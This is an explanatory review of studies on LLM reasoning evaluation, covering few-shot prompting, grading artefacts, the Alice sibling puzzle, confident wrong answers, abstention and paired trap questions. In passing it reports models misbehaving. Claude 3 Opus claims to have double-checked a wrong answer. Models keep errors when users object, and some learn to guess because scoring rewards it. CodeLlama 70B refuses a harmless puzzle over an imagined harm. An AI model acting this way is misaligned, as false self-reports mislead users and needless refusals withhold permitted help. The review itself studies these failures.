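In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined whether worked examples still help newer models with mathematics. They tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on the 1,319 grade-school word problems of GSM8K and the 5,000 competition problems of MATH. They instructed the model in every prompt, with or without examples, to reason step by step and put its final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`.

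The apparent gain from examples on GSM8K came from how replies were graded. Common evaluation programs such as OpenCompass take the last number in a reply as the answer. One zero-shot reply gave the correct answer, 6, in a box, but the program recorded 12. The worked examples ended with sentences like "So the answer is 6", so a model that imitated them put its answer last.

When Cheng and colleagues graded the boxed number instead, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot ones, but the comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot grading. They then used the corrected grader for every condition and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. The strong models generally did as well or better without examples. When prompts with examples did score higher, the gain was typically about 0.2 percentage points.

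Adding examples, like changing the wording, can change many answers while leaving the average about the same. Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, 92 wrong only without them and 91 wrong only with them. A tester who looked only at the 92 apparent improvements would miss that almost as many answers seemed to get worse.

Even with correct grading, examples clearly raised the accuracy of three weaker models: Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefit, because Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer but much smaller than the two older models, did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that a few more demonstrations add nothing.

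They also masked parts of the examples to see which mattered. In one experiment, still with the old grader, they replaced the questions with "xxx", then the questions and the reasoning, then everything. Accuracy fell at each stage. Keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped, but masking everything returned the score to the zero-shot level. Because this grader took the last number as the answer, the experiment mainly measured how well the examples got models to end with their answer.

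In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues masked half the words in the examples, masked all of them, or shuffled them into nonsense. The accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models usually changed little, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with half the words masked. The researchers conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. However, if intact examples don't raise the score, destroying them can't remove a benefit, so the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that nonsense in the prompt did little harm.

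All of this concerns mathematics, where the rules are public and models have trained on them extensively. A relational puzzle can depend on a convention the tester invented, such as whose relation to whom the answer should describe. A model can't learn from earlier training which convention applies, so examples could still help strong models with these puzzles.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found an even larger format problem while trying to reproduce someone else's results. Models were originally prompted to give only the final answer to a mathematics problem, "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`", and every reply was cut off after 50 tokens. Some models boxed the placeholder word "ANSWER". Others began to reason and ran out of tokens before boxing an answer.

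Westerhoff and colleagues then added one solved example, "What is 1+1?", with a boxed 2 as its answer. They tested both prompts on the same 10,000 questions.

| Model | No example | One example | Main format failure without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% | 22.6% | no box in 99.5% of replies |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% | 34.8% | no box in 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 37.0% | no box in 42.6% |
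| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 33.7% | copied placeholder in 43.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 16.3% | 19.3% | copied placeholder in 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.4% | 19.2% | no box in 2.4% |

The example, 1 + 1 = 2, improved five of the six models on competition mathematics because it showed them what to put in the box and that they should do so immediately. It was too simple to teach them how to solve the problems. Llama 3.2 3B, which rarely broke the format, gained nothing.

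The example did not make up for the token limit. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 75 percent of Qwen3-32B's replies still contained no box, and the model scored 5.6 percent. With the same prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 37.0 percent. Westerhoff and colleagues also got Qwen3-32B to include a box in every reply without an example, by using another prompt and starting the model's reply for it. Its accuracy was then 48.8 percent.

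The method under study uses a small network to choose which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. Because the format problem was overlooked, the method appeared to make some models better at mathematics with the original prompt. Westerhoff and colleagues traced these gains to replies that now had a readable answer. In their own setup, where the prompt included the example, the network's first choice was always to run the layers in their normal order.

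A model given a kinship prompt that asks for an answer "in the form [RELATION]" may make the same mistake and reply "[RELATION]". The tester can catch this by reading a few dozen replies or by counting those that contain no accepted term.

### Kinship and spatial puzzles with and without examples

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence about relational puzzles. It compares StepGame and CLUTRR results for prompts with no examples, with four solved puzzles showing only the answers, and with the same four puzzles showing written reasoning. Each result comes from a single run on about 1,000 puzzles. The newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025, which was tested at two levels of reasoning effort.

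| Model | StepGame, 3 steps: none | Bare | Worked | CLUTRR: none | Bare | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4% | 41.2% | 60.0% | 24.2% | 18.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 36.6% | 69.4% | 45.5% | 36.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.6% | 71.4% | 76.0% | 47.9% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 44.7% | 45.1% | 69.3% | 28.6% | 31.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 73.2% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

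Four correct examples cut GPT-4o's StepGame score almost in half, probably because they gave only short answers, such as "[top_left]", and so stopped the model from reasoning. Without examples, its replies to these puzzles averaged 197 tokens, although the prompt didn't ask for any working and an answer alone takes only a few tokens. With worked examples, its replies averaged 235 tokens and its score returned to the level it had reached without examples. The lengths of its replies after the answer-only examples would show whether this explanation is correct.

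Worked examples had the opposite effect on GPT-5. At minimal effort, where it reasons very little, they raised its StepGame score by almost 25 points, and on ten-step stories from 27.5 to 60.5 percent. At medium effort, where it already reasons before answering, they made no difference to its StepGame scores. On the three-step stories there was probably little left to gain, because roughly a tenth of StepGame's official answers are wrong.

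The models probably did not gain by copying the method in the StepGame examples, because two of the four worked solutions contain faulty reasoning. In one story, Y is below and to the left of X, and Y is directly below U. If Y is at (0, 0), then X is at (1, 1) and U is at (0, 1), so X is directly to the right of U. The worked solution concludes that X "must be top right of U" but then gives the answer as "right". Another solution compares one object's direction from U with a second object's direction from S, as if U and S were in the same place. Both solutions still end with the correct label. The examples did clearly show that a reply should list the facts and work through them before answering.

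The CLUTRR examples also hint at the answer key's conventions. In one of them, Edd is Marion's brother and Washington's father, and Bird is Washington's uncle. The official answer is that Bird is Marion's brother, although he could be a brother of Washington's mother. This example shows a model which of the two possibilities the answer key counts as correct.

GPT-5 at medium effort was the model best placed to use such hints, but its CLUTRR score was 5.8 points lower with bare examples than with none, a larger drop than chance would usually produce with this many puzzles. The cause is unclear. Written rules seem to work better. In *Less but Sufficient*, they roughly doubled GPT-5's CLUTRR score, although the prompt also let the model decline to answer. An instruction can state every rule, whereas four examples can illustrate only a few, and the model has to guess how far each one extends.

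The CLUTRR prompts differed in their permitted terms as well as their examples. The prompt with worked solutions listed 21 terms instead of 24, leaving out the four for great-grandparents and great-grandchildren and adding "sister-in-law". This is unlikely to explain gains of more than 20 points, but it could affect the smaller differences.

Examples helped more when the task was to extract facts. GPT-4 Turbo read stories of 20 StepGame sentences and had to list every relation in a fixed notation, along with the two objects in the question. Without examples, it got everything right in 74.0 percent of the stories, compared with 87.4 percent with plain examples and 91.9 percent with worked ones. Examples are a compact way to show conventions such as the notation and the treatment of phrases like "at the 9:00 position".

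### Examples that hurt and examples a task depends on

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the commentary on a soccer shootout and asked who had won. Each team shot five times. Some versions changed the rules so that a miss scored a point or the lower score won, but every version required only counting. The models averaged 94.6 percent without examples and 81.8 percent with three solved matches in the prompt.

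The comparison is seriously flawed because the few-shot questions came from the harder half of the zero-shot questions, those the models had missed most often. The models got 5.4 percent of the zero-shot questions wrong. Even if all those errors fell in the harder half, the error rate there would have been 10.8 percent. With examples it was 18.2 percent, so at least 7 points of the 12.8-point increase need another explanation.

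The evidence is clearer for the two reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra answered all 700 zero-shot questions correctly, so no subset of those questions could have been hard for them. With examples in the prompt, their average scores fell to about 92 and 97 percent.

Unfamiliar rules can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell by 11.8 points under ordinary soccer rules. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models weren't used to this style of prompt. Each prompt now contained four match reports instead of one, so a model could also have counted shots from the wrong match, or answered in a form that the grader didn't recognize. Sorting the wrong replies by type of error would distinguish these causes. In kinship puzzles, if the examples reuse names, a model that has read that Emil is Rosa's son in one family may similarly carry that fact over to the next.

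In other tasks, removing the examples severely hurts performance. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested models as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. The tests included 55 tasks in a simulated household and 55 questions that required looking up information.

| Model | Household tasks solved: with examples | Without | Questions answered: with examples | Without |
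|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 33 | 17 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 35 | 24 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 39 | 17 | 16 |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on the household tasks fell from 89 to 5 percent, though its ability to plan chores had not changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses to ordinary models' reliance on examples to follow instructions, and suggest that the two reasoning models (the last two rows) could work out more for themselves. Another likely factor is that the simulator accepts only certain commands, which a model may be unable to infer without examples.

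The questions, which need no such commands, showed almost no effect. A small relational puzzle is usually more like these questions, because one or two sentences can specify the whole answer format. It is more like the household tasks if the tester expects an unusual notation but doesn't describe it. In that case, a large gain from examples suggests that the zero-shot instruction was incomplete.

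### Four prompts that separate the effects

A tester can find out what examples contribute by giving the same kinship puzzles to a model in four conditions:

1. **Zero-shot:** a complete instruction and no examples.
2. **Format-only examples:** trivial questions, such as the color of snow, with answers in the required form.
3. **Examples from another relation type:** solved puzzles about directions or the order of events. These show how to combine facts but reveal nothing about kinship terms.
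4. **Full examples:** solved kinship puzzles.

All conditions should use the same instruction, token limit and grader, and the three that include examples should use the same number of them. If the model may reason in its reply, each example should include a line of working, even the one about snow. Otherwise the examples may shorten the replies, as they probably did for GPT-4o. Reasoning budgets can change scores by themselves, so the tester should also record how much the model wrote in each condition.

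Full examples should come from outside the test, use different names and have varied answers. For each test puzzle, the tester should leave out any example with the same answer or the same pair of relations, since the model could copy its answer. Several sets of examples are better than one, for the same reason that several wordings are.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results. They are percentages of right answers for five imaginary models.

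| Model | Zero-shot | Format-only | Other relation type | Full | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 93 | 94 | 94 | The model solved the puzzles but answered in a form that the grader couldn't use |
| B | 48 | 50 | 80 | 81 | Seeing facts combined step by step helped, whatever the subject |
| C | 61 | 62 | 63 | 92 | The model lacked a kinship convention, or the examples gave away answers |
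| D | 94 | 93 | 78 | 76 | The solved puzzles distracted the model or changed how it replied |
| E | 55 | 56 | 54 | 57 | Nothing in the examples addressed the cause of the errors |

The next step for model A is to reread its zero-shot replies. If they contain the right relations, a better instruction or grader should recover most of the 41 points without examples.

Model B's result could mean that it learned a method from the examples or that it started writing out its reasoning. To tell these apart, the tester can add "Work through the facts one at a time" to the zero-shot prompt. If that alone brings the score to about 80 percent, the model could already apply the method and needed only an instruction to do so.

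For Model C, the tester can instead write the conventions into the instruction, such as "Say what the first person is to the second" and "Assume that siblings share both parents". If the zero-shot score rises to about 92 percent, the missing conventions caused the low score. If it stays near 61 percent, the examples may have shown the model how to combine family relations in particular, or leaked answers. Replacing the examples with ones that share no relation pairs or answers with the test puzzles would help separate these two explanations.

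Model D's results show why the zero-shot score should always appear beside the few-shot one. A tester who used only the prompt with full examples would report 76 percent for a model that can solve at least 94 percent of the puzzles. Model E's flat scores rule out a format problem that examples can fix, but they don't show that the model lacks the capability, because the token limit, the wording or the answer key could still be causing its failures.

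Differences of a point or two, such as those between model E's scores, can't be interpreted without the paired comparison described earlier. A strong model may show no larger differences on short puzzles, because it already solves nearly all of them without examples.

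## Why models give confident wrong answers

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even when the prompt is clear, along with an orderly explanation and a claim to have checked it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues documented many such errors in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), using a single question about siblings. They extended the work to reasoning models in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026).

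### Counting the sisters of Alice's brother

Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother. How many sisters does her brother have? He has five, because Alice is his sister too. In general, if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, each brother has M + 1 sisters. The typical wrong answer is M, which leaves Alice out.

Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024, gave that answer in four numbered steps, and the explanation is persuasive because only the last step is wrong. The earlier steps correctly state that Alice has four sisters and a brother, that he belongs to the same family, and that all of Alice's sisters are his sisters too. The last step concludes that he must have as many sisters as Alice does. The response also included a claim that the model had double-checked the logic and found no errors.

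Other models answered M through different reasoning. In a puzzle where Alice has four brothers and one sister, Llama 3 70B counted Alice as her own sister and answered 1.

Nezhurina and colleagues used four versions of the question:

| Brothers (N) | Sisters (M) | Right answer | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each version came with three prompts. One simply asked for a solution, one told the model to think carefully and double-check, and one allowed only the answer. Every combination of model, version and prompt ran at least 30 times.

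GPT-4o did best, averaging 64.9 percent correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43.1 percent. The table compares rounded averages for six models from 2023 and 2024 with their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | Sibling question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.0% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.0% | 5% |
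| Command R+ | 70.7% | 0% |

The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between versions of the puzzle. With all three prompts, GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. Each of those results comes from 60 runs, so its standard error is at most 6.5 percentage points, and random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

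The averages also depend on which prompts they include. In 2026, Nezhurina and colleagues left the answer-only prompt out of their main figures, which lowered GPT-4o's average to 58.9 percent and raised Claude 3 Opus's to 50.7 percent. GPT-4o therefore probably did better on the answer-only prompt than on prompts that let it write out its reasoning.

### What the control questions rule out

A model might fail because it can't handle family words, can't add, or doesn't register that Alice is a girl. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sentence about Alice's siblings and changed the question:

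| Control question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and carrying out an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Most models scored close to 100 percent on all three controls, and their scores no longer varied much between versions. Even Command R+, which never solved the original question, solved the controls. The researchers conclude that the models had the necessary basic skills but failed to recognize the structure of the problem.

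However, none of the controls requires the model to take a converse. In the original question, the model knows that he is Alice's brother and has to infer that Alice is his sister. The controls leave open whether models struggled with that step or simply didn't think to take it. The number of Alice's sisters is also right there in the text, ready to be copied. (The car-wash question in the next section has a similar trap, because the short distance suggests walking although the car has to come along.)

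Adding "Alice is female" to the question raised average scores, although the word "she" already supplied that information. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B improved on all four versions, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near zero. Where the added sentence led to the right answer, the original error was an elicitation failure. The added sentence may have helped by drawing attention to Alice as someone to count.

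A common remedy for unreliable answers is majority voting, in which the tester runs the same prompt many times and takes the most frequent answer. This works only if the right answer is the most frequent one. When Alice had four sisters, even the better models answered 4 more often than the correct 5. If a model answers 5 in 30 percent of runs and 4 in the rest, a majority vote over 15 runs will be right only 5 percent of the time. If the percentages were reversed, voting would raise accuracy from 70 to 95 percent.

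### Objections to the sibling question

The expected answer assumes that siblings share both parents, as many kinship puzzles do. To remove this assumption, the researchers wrote a version about male and female friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still did well with some numbers and badly with others, so ambiguity about parents can't be the main cause.

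Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that four versions are very few, and running each one 60 times does not make up for that. They also assume that changing the numbers leaves the difficulty the same, which the results give some reason to doubt. GPT-4 did well with one sister and badly with four. With "Alice is female" added, GPT-4o was nearly always right when Alice had one or two sisters, but was right much less often when she had four or six. Perhaps the models track everyone more accurately in a small group. Testing every number from one to seven, and separately varying the order of "brothers" and "sisters", would show whether this pattern is real.

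The temperature setting may also have exaggerated the swings. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes likely words even likelier. If a model has to choose between two one-word answers and gives one of them probability p at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 0.1, a probability of 60 percent becomes 98 percent and one of 40 percent becomes 2 percent, so a modest change in the model's preference can look like a switch from success to failure. But the researchers found the same main pattern at other settings, and temperature can't explain why the preference changes with the numbers.

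Contamination is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the question today. The question has been public since May 2024, so later models may have seen it in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, was right almost every time on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but it did badly on a new version that mentioned both. In one example, Bob is Alice's brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the model must work out how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because Bob is her brother and so are his six brothers.

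To test whether training could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100 percent on most of the original versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still failed on the question that mentioned both siblings. This shows that contamination could explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, but not that it does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released only weeks after the question was published, which left little time for the question to enter its training data.

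### The same problem with reasoning models

Because of the contamination risk, Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on three less exposed problems: the one about friends, a harder one about cousins and one about overlapping circles of colleagues. The table compares scores on the friends problem with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
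|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning clearly helped. Across the three problems, the largest ordinary models averaged below 20 percent, while most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30 and 60 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent.

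Accuracy still varied widely, even for o3-mini. On the colleagues problem, its accuracy was again higher with the smaller number, at above 90 percent when Alice had one female colleague and below 10 percent when she had six, with nothing else changed.

These results come from models that are now well behind the frontier, since o3-mini dates from January 2025. We can't infer from the results how often the leading models of late 2026 make this mistake. A correct answer to the published question would be weak evidence that a model no longer makes the mistake, so a tester should use a new problem with the same structure.

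### When a story tells events out of order

Puzzles about time can also tempt a model into a wrong answer, because a text may not mention events in the order they happened. For example, a puzzle might say, "Lena signed the lease on Monday. She had seen the flat the week before." Lena saw the flat first, but a model that follows the order of the sentences will answer that she signed the lease first.

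*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the October 2026 study of 360 narratives, measured how often this happens. Each model received a story and a list of its events, and had to give the relation between every pair. These are the scores for pairs in which one event came before the other:

| Model | Told in order of occurrence | Told in reverse order | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
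| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% | 12.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% | 8.2 |

The scores are low partly because missing and badly formatted answers count as wrong. For three of the models, 73.9 to 76.5 percent of the wrong answers they did give on reversed pairs followed the order of telling. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the share was 47.0 percent.

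The order of telling may have misled the models, but the list of events is another possible cause. The list and the story put the two events in the same order for 93.3 percent of pairs, and "before" was the most common answer overall. A model that tended to answer "before" for whichever event came first in the list would make many of the same mistakes as one misled by the order of telling.

The researchers tried to separate these influences with a logistic regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of a right answer while others stay fixed. With the distance between sentences and the correct relation held fixed, telling events in reverse had no significant effect for any of the four models. But this analysis was inconclusive, because among these pairs the correct relation is "after" exactly when the list gives the later event first. Holding the relation fixed therefore also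 removed the effect of the list's order.

A second regression tested whether the two orders together lowered the odds of a right answer more than their separate effects would predict. They did for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. For DeepSeek, the odds were about a fifth of what the separate effects implied. The estimate for GPT-6 Luna was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

The models' accuracy supports this reading. DeepSeek was right at least 90.9 percent of the time except when the story and the list both gave the events in a misleading order. In that case its accuracy fell to 73.9 percent, and GPT-6 Luna's fell to 71.1 percent. Gemini did badly whenever the list gave the later event first, whatever the order in the story. For the two strongest models, then, a misleading order in the story lowered accuracy mainly when the list repeated it.

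Most errors seem to have come from misreading the story rather than from combining facts incorrectly. For events at least two sentences apart, the researchers looked for cases in which a model gave two correct relations that together implied the right answer, but still got that answer wrong. These made up only 4.4 percent of DeepSeek's errors and at most 2.8 percent of the other models'. The pattern may differ for short puzzles, since the narratives contained 8 to 78 events.

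A tester can check for this problem by presenting the same facts in both orders. If the prompt also lists the events or the answer options, the tester should vary their order independently of the order of facts in the story.

### Four meanings of "confident"

People who call a wrong answer confident may mean that the model worded it firmly, stated a high percentage, assigned a high probability to that answer internally, or keeps giving the same answer. These measures can conflict, so testers should say which one they mean.

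| Meaning | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Read the reply for words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" | The model may sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong |
| Stated confidence | Ask how likely the answer is to be right | The number is another piece of generated text and can be wrong too |
| Token probability | Read the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer | Many commercial models don't provide it, and earlier reasoning affects it |
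| Agreement across runs | Repeat the prompt and count how often the answer recurs | A model can repeat the same mistake, and a low temperature inflates agreement |

Many of the wrong answers to the sibling question were confident in tone. Command R+ called one wrong conclusion "straightforward and clear". Some explanations had little to do with the question. For example, CodeLlama 70B refused to answer, citing possible harm to a person with Down syndrome, though the question mentioned no such person.

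Nezhurina and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as precisely as possible. The models usually reported high confidence in wrong answers and often kept those answers when a user objected. The researchers present this mainly through examples and do not compare the confidence reported for right and wrong answers. That comparison matters because stated confidence can warn users of mistakes only if it is lower for wrong answers, for example 60 percent rather than 95 percent.

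A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. Token probabilities can be calibrated even if the model's tone is not. If a model reasons before answering, though, the probability of its final answer can be misleading, because once it has written "therefore, he has 4 sisters", it will almost certainly put 4 on the answer line, however doubtful the reasoning was.

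A model can sound confident in a wrong answer whether or not it gives the same answer when asked again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each date looked like a fact on its own, but repeating the question exposed the guessing. Repetition would not have exposed the error about Alice's four sisters, because the same wrong number kept coming back.

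Logical consistency does not guarantee correct answers either. In the narrative study, DeepSeek contradicted itself on only 0.3 percent of pairs when it gave the relation between two events in both directions, but it was wrong on 24.7 percent of the pairs it answered.

### Why guessing pays

Some prompts prevent a model from expressing doubt. If it may output only a number, it can't add that the puzzle seems ambiguous. Even when the prompt allows a longer answer, scoring does little to discourage guessing if it penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know".

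Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and that models trained to do well on them learn to guess. They compare two models with the same knowledge. Model A says when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 80 of 100 puzzles and can narrow each of the other 20 down to two equally likely answers. Model B will get about ten of those right, so it will score about 90 to Model A's 80.

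| Points for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 |
| −1 | 80 | 80 |
| −3 | 80 | 60 |

Under ordinary grading, Model B looks better although it gives ten wrong answers and Model A gives none. In general, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right should expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive when

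p > c/(1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 50 percent, and with a penalty of three points, above 75 percent. The model can take the penalty into account only if the prompt states it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MATH and MMLU-Pro, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also attributes confident wrong answers to training on human ratings, which can reward confident replies whether or not they are right.

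Errors can begin before any such training. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit for a base model, one that has only learned to imitate a large body of text:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors. The same model's probabilities are used to sort an equal mixture of valid and erroneous statements, and err_iiv is the share sorted wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures poor calibration, which they argue is small in base models. For facts without a pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, the sorting is little better than a coin toss, so the lower bound on err is high even if the training text contained no mistakes.

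The sibling question is different because its answer follows from the text. A model that answers 4 almost every time may have no internal signal of uncertainty, so better grading would not necessarily make it decline to answer. Rewards for guessing best explain errors when the model has some such signal, or when the facts don't determine the answer.

### Whether reasoning models know when not to answer

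When a puzzle lacks a necessary fact, a model should abstain, or decline to answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) that more reasoning often doesn't help a model notice that a fact is missing.

One study tested open reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary quantity removed. Others had false premises, unknown answers or missing context. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model, if so, to stop reasoning as soon as possible and abstain.

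Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones. Their chains of thought were at least as long on the unanswerable questions and probably longer, with an estimated probability of 85 percent. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning.

In four of the six pairs, the ordinary version of the model did better at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training models to reason caused the problem. But reasoning training also tends to improve answers to solvable questions, which could account for part of the wider gap between answering and abstaining even if abstention stays the same.

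The study also analyzed responses from 83 people. They recognized unanswerable questions more often than the models did and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison favors the participants because they saw examples of both types and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free replies that another model classified.

Further training reduced the problem. The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They rewarded correct results and penalized any reasoning after the model had settled whether something was missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7 percent and chains of thought became 44 percent shorter, while the models could still solve answerable questions. At least some of the failure to abstain was therefore a tendency that training could change. The study didn't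 include the largest current models, so it is unclear whether they have the same tendency.

A tester who measures abstention has to decide what counts as abstaining. The grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists making assumptions and pointing out problems with the question as signs of abstention, along with saying "I don't know." Under that rule, "five, if they all share both parents" might count as abstention, although it is the best possible reply to the sibling question. It is safer to record separately whether the model named an answer and whether it stated an assumption.

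Abstaining too often is also a failure, but an abstention can be justified. Some of GPT-5's abstentions on CLUTRR probably were, when the prompt left out the family rules. For each puzzle, the tester should record whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained, and check whether the facts determine the answer before counting an abstention as an error.

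## Checking right answers with paired puzzles

Right answers can also mislead a tester. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, which sells access to many models through one service. On the first try, 42 models chose walking. Over ten further tries, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did.

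The reasoning behind some of the right answers had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the ten repeats it made much the same argument but chose walking every time. In a later round, on Opper's *I want to wash my car* page, all six models chose driving. Sonar Pro's reply cited write-ups of the car-wash test, so it may have found the answer instead of working it out.

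A model that always says "drive" would also pass. To catch it, a tester can ask a second version in which the person wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the sensible choice. Unlike the control questions for the sibling puzzle, which tested the skills behind an answer, this version tests whether the answer changes when it should. Without such versions, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score on the 1,145 trap questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The best of the 12 models tested avoided 54.8 percent of the traps.

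### Selectivity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, turned this idea into a measure. Call driving the cautious action and walking the easy one. Let p_A be the share of replies that choose the cautious action when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R the share that still choose it after an edit has removed the requirement. Then

S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = (1 + S)/2

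S is the selectivity, and balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing. A model that always answers both versions correctly has a selectivity of 1.

On 100 paired questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 91 percent. GPT-5.4 had p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 80 percent. The two models were only 8 points apart on the questions where the requirement applied.

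### How distance competes with the hidden requirement

Li and colleagues first tested the car-wash question on seven open models, whose internal probabilities can be read directly. They scored each answer as log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model favors walking. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car settled the decision, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance.

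| Model | Score at 10 m: coffee | Score at 10 m: car wash | First distance that favors driving: coffee | First distance that favors driving: car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need to have the car at the car wash pushed every model toward driving, but in six of the seven the short distance outweighed it. Qwen3-32B's score at 10 meters fell from 8.4 to 4.9, which still made walking about 130 times as likely as driving. The model began to favor driving only at 2 kilometers, although the car has to be there at any distance.

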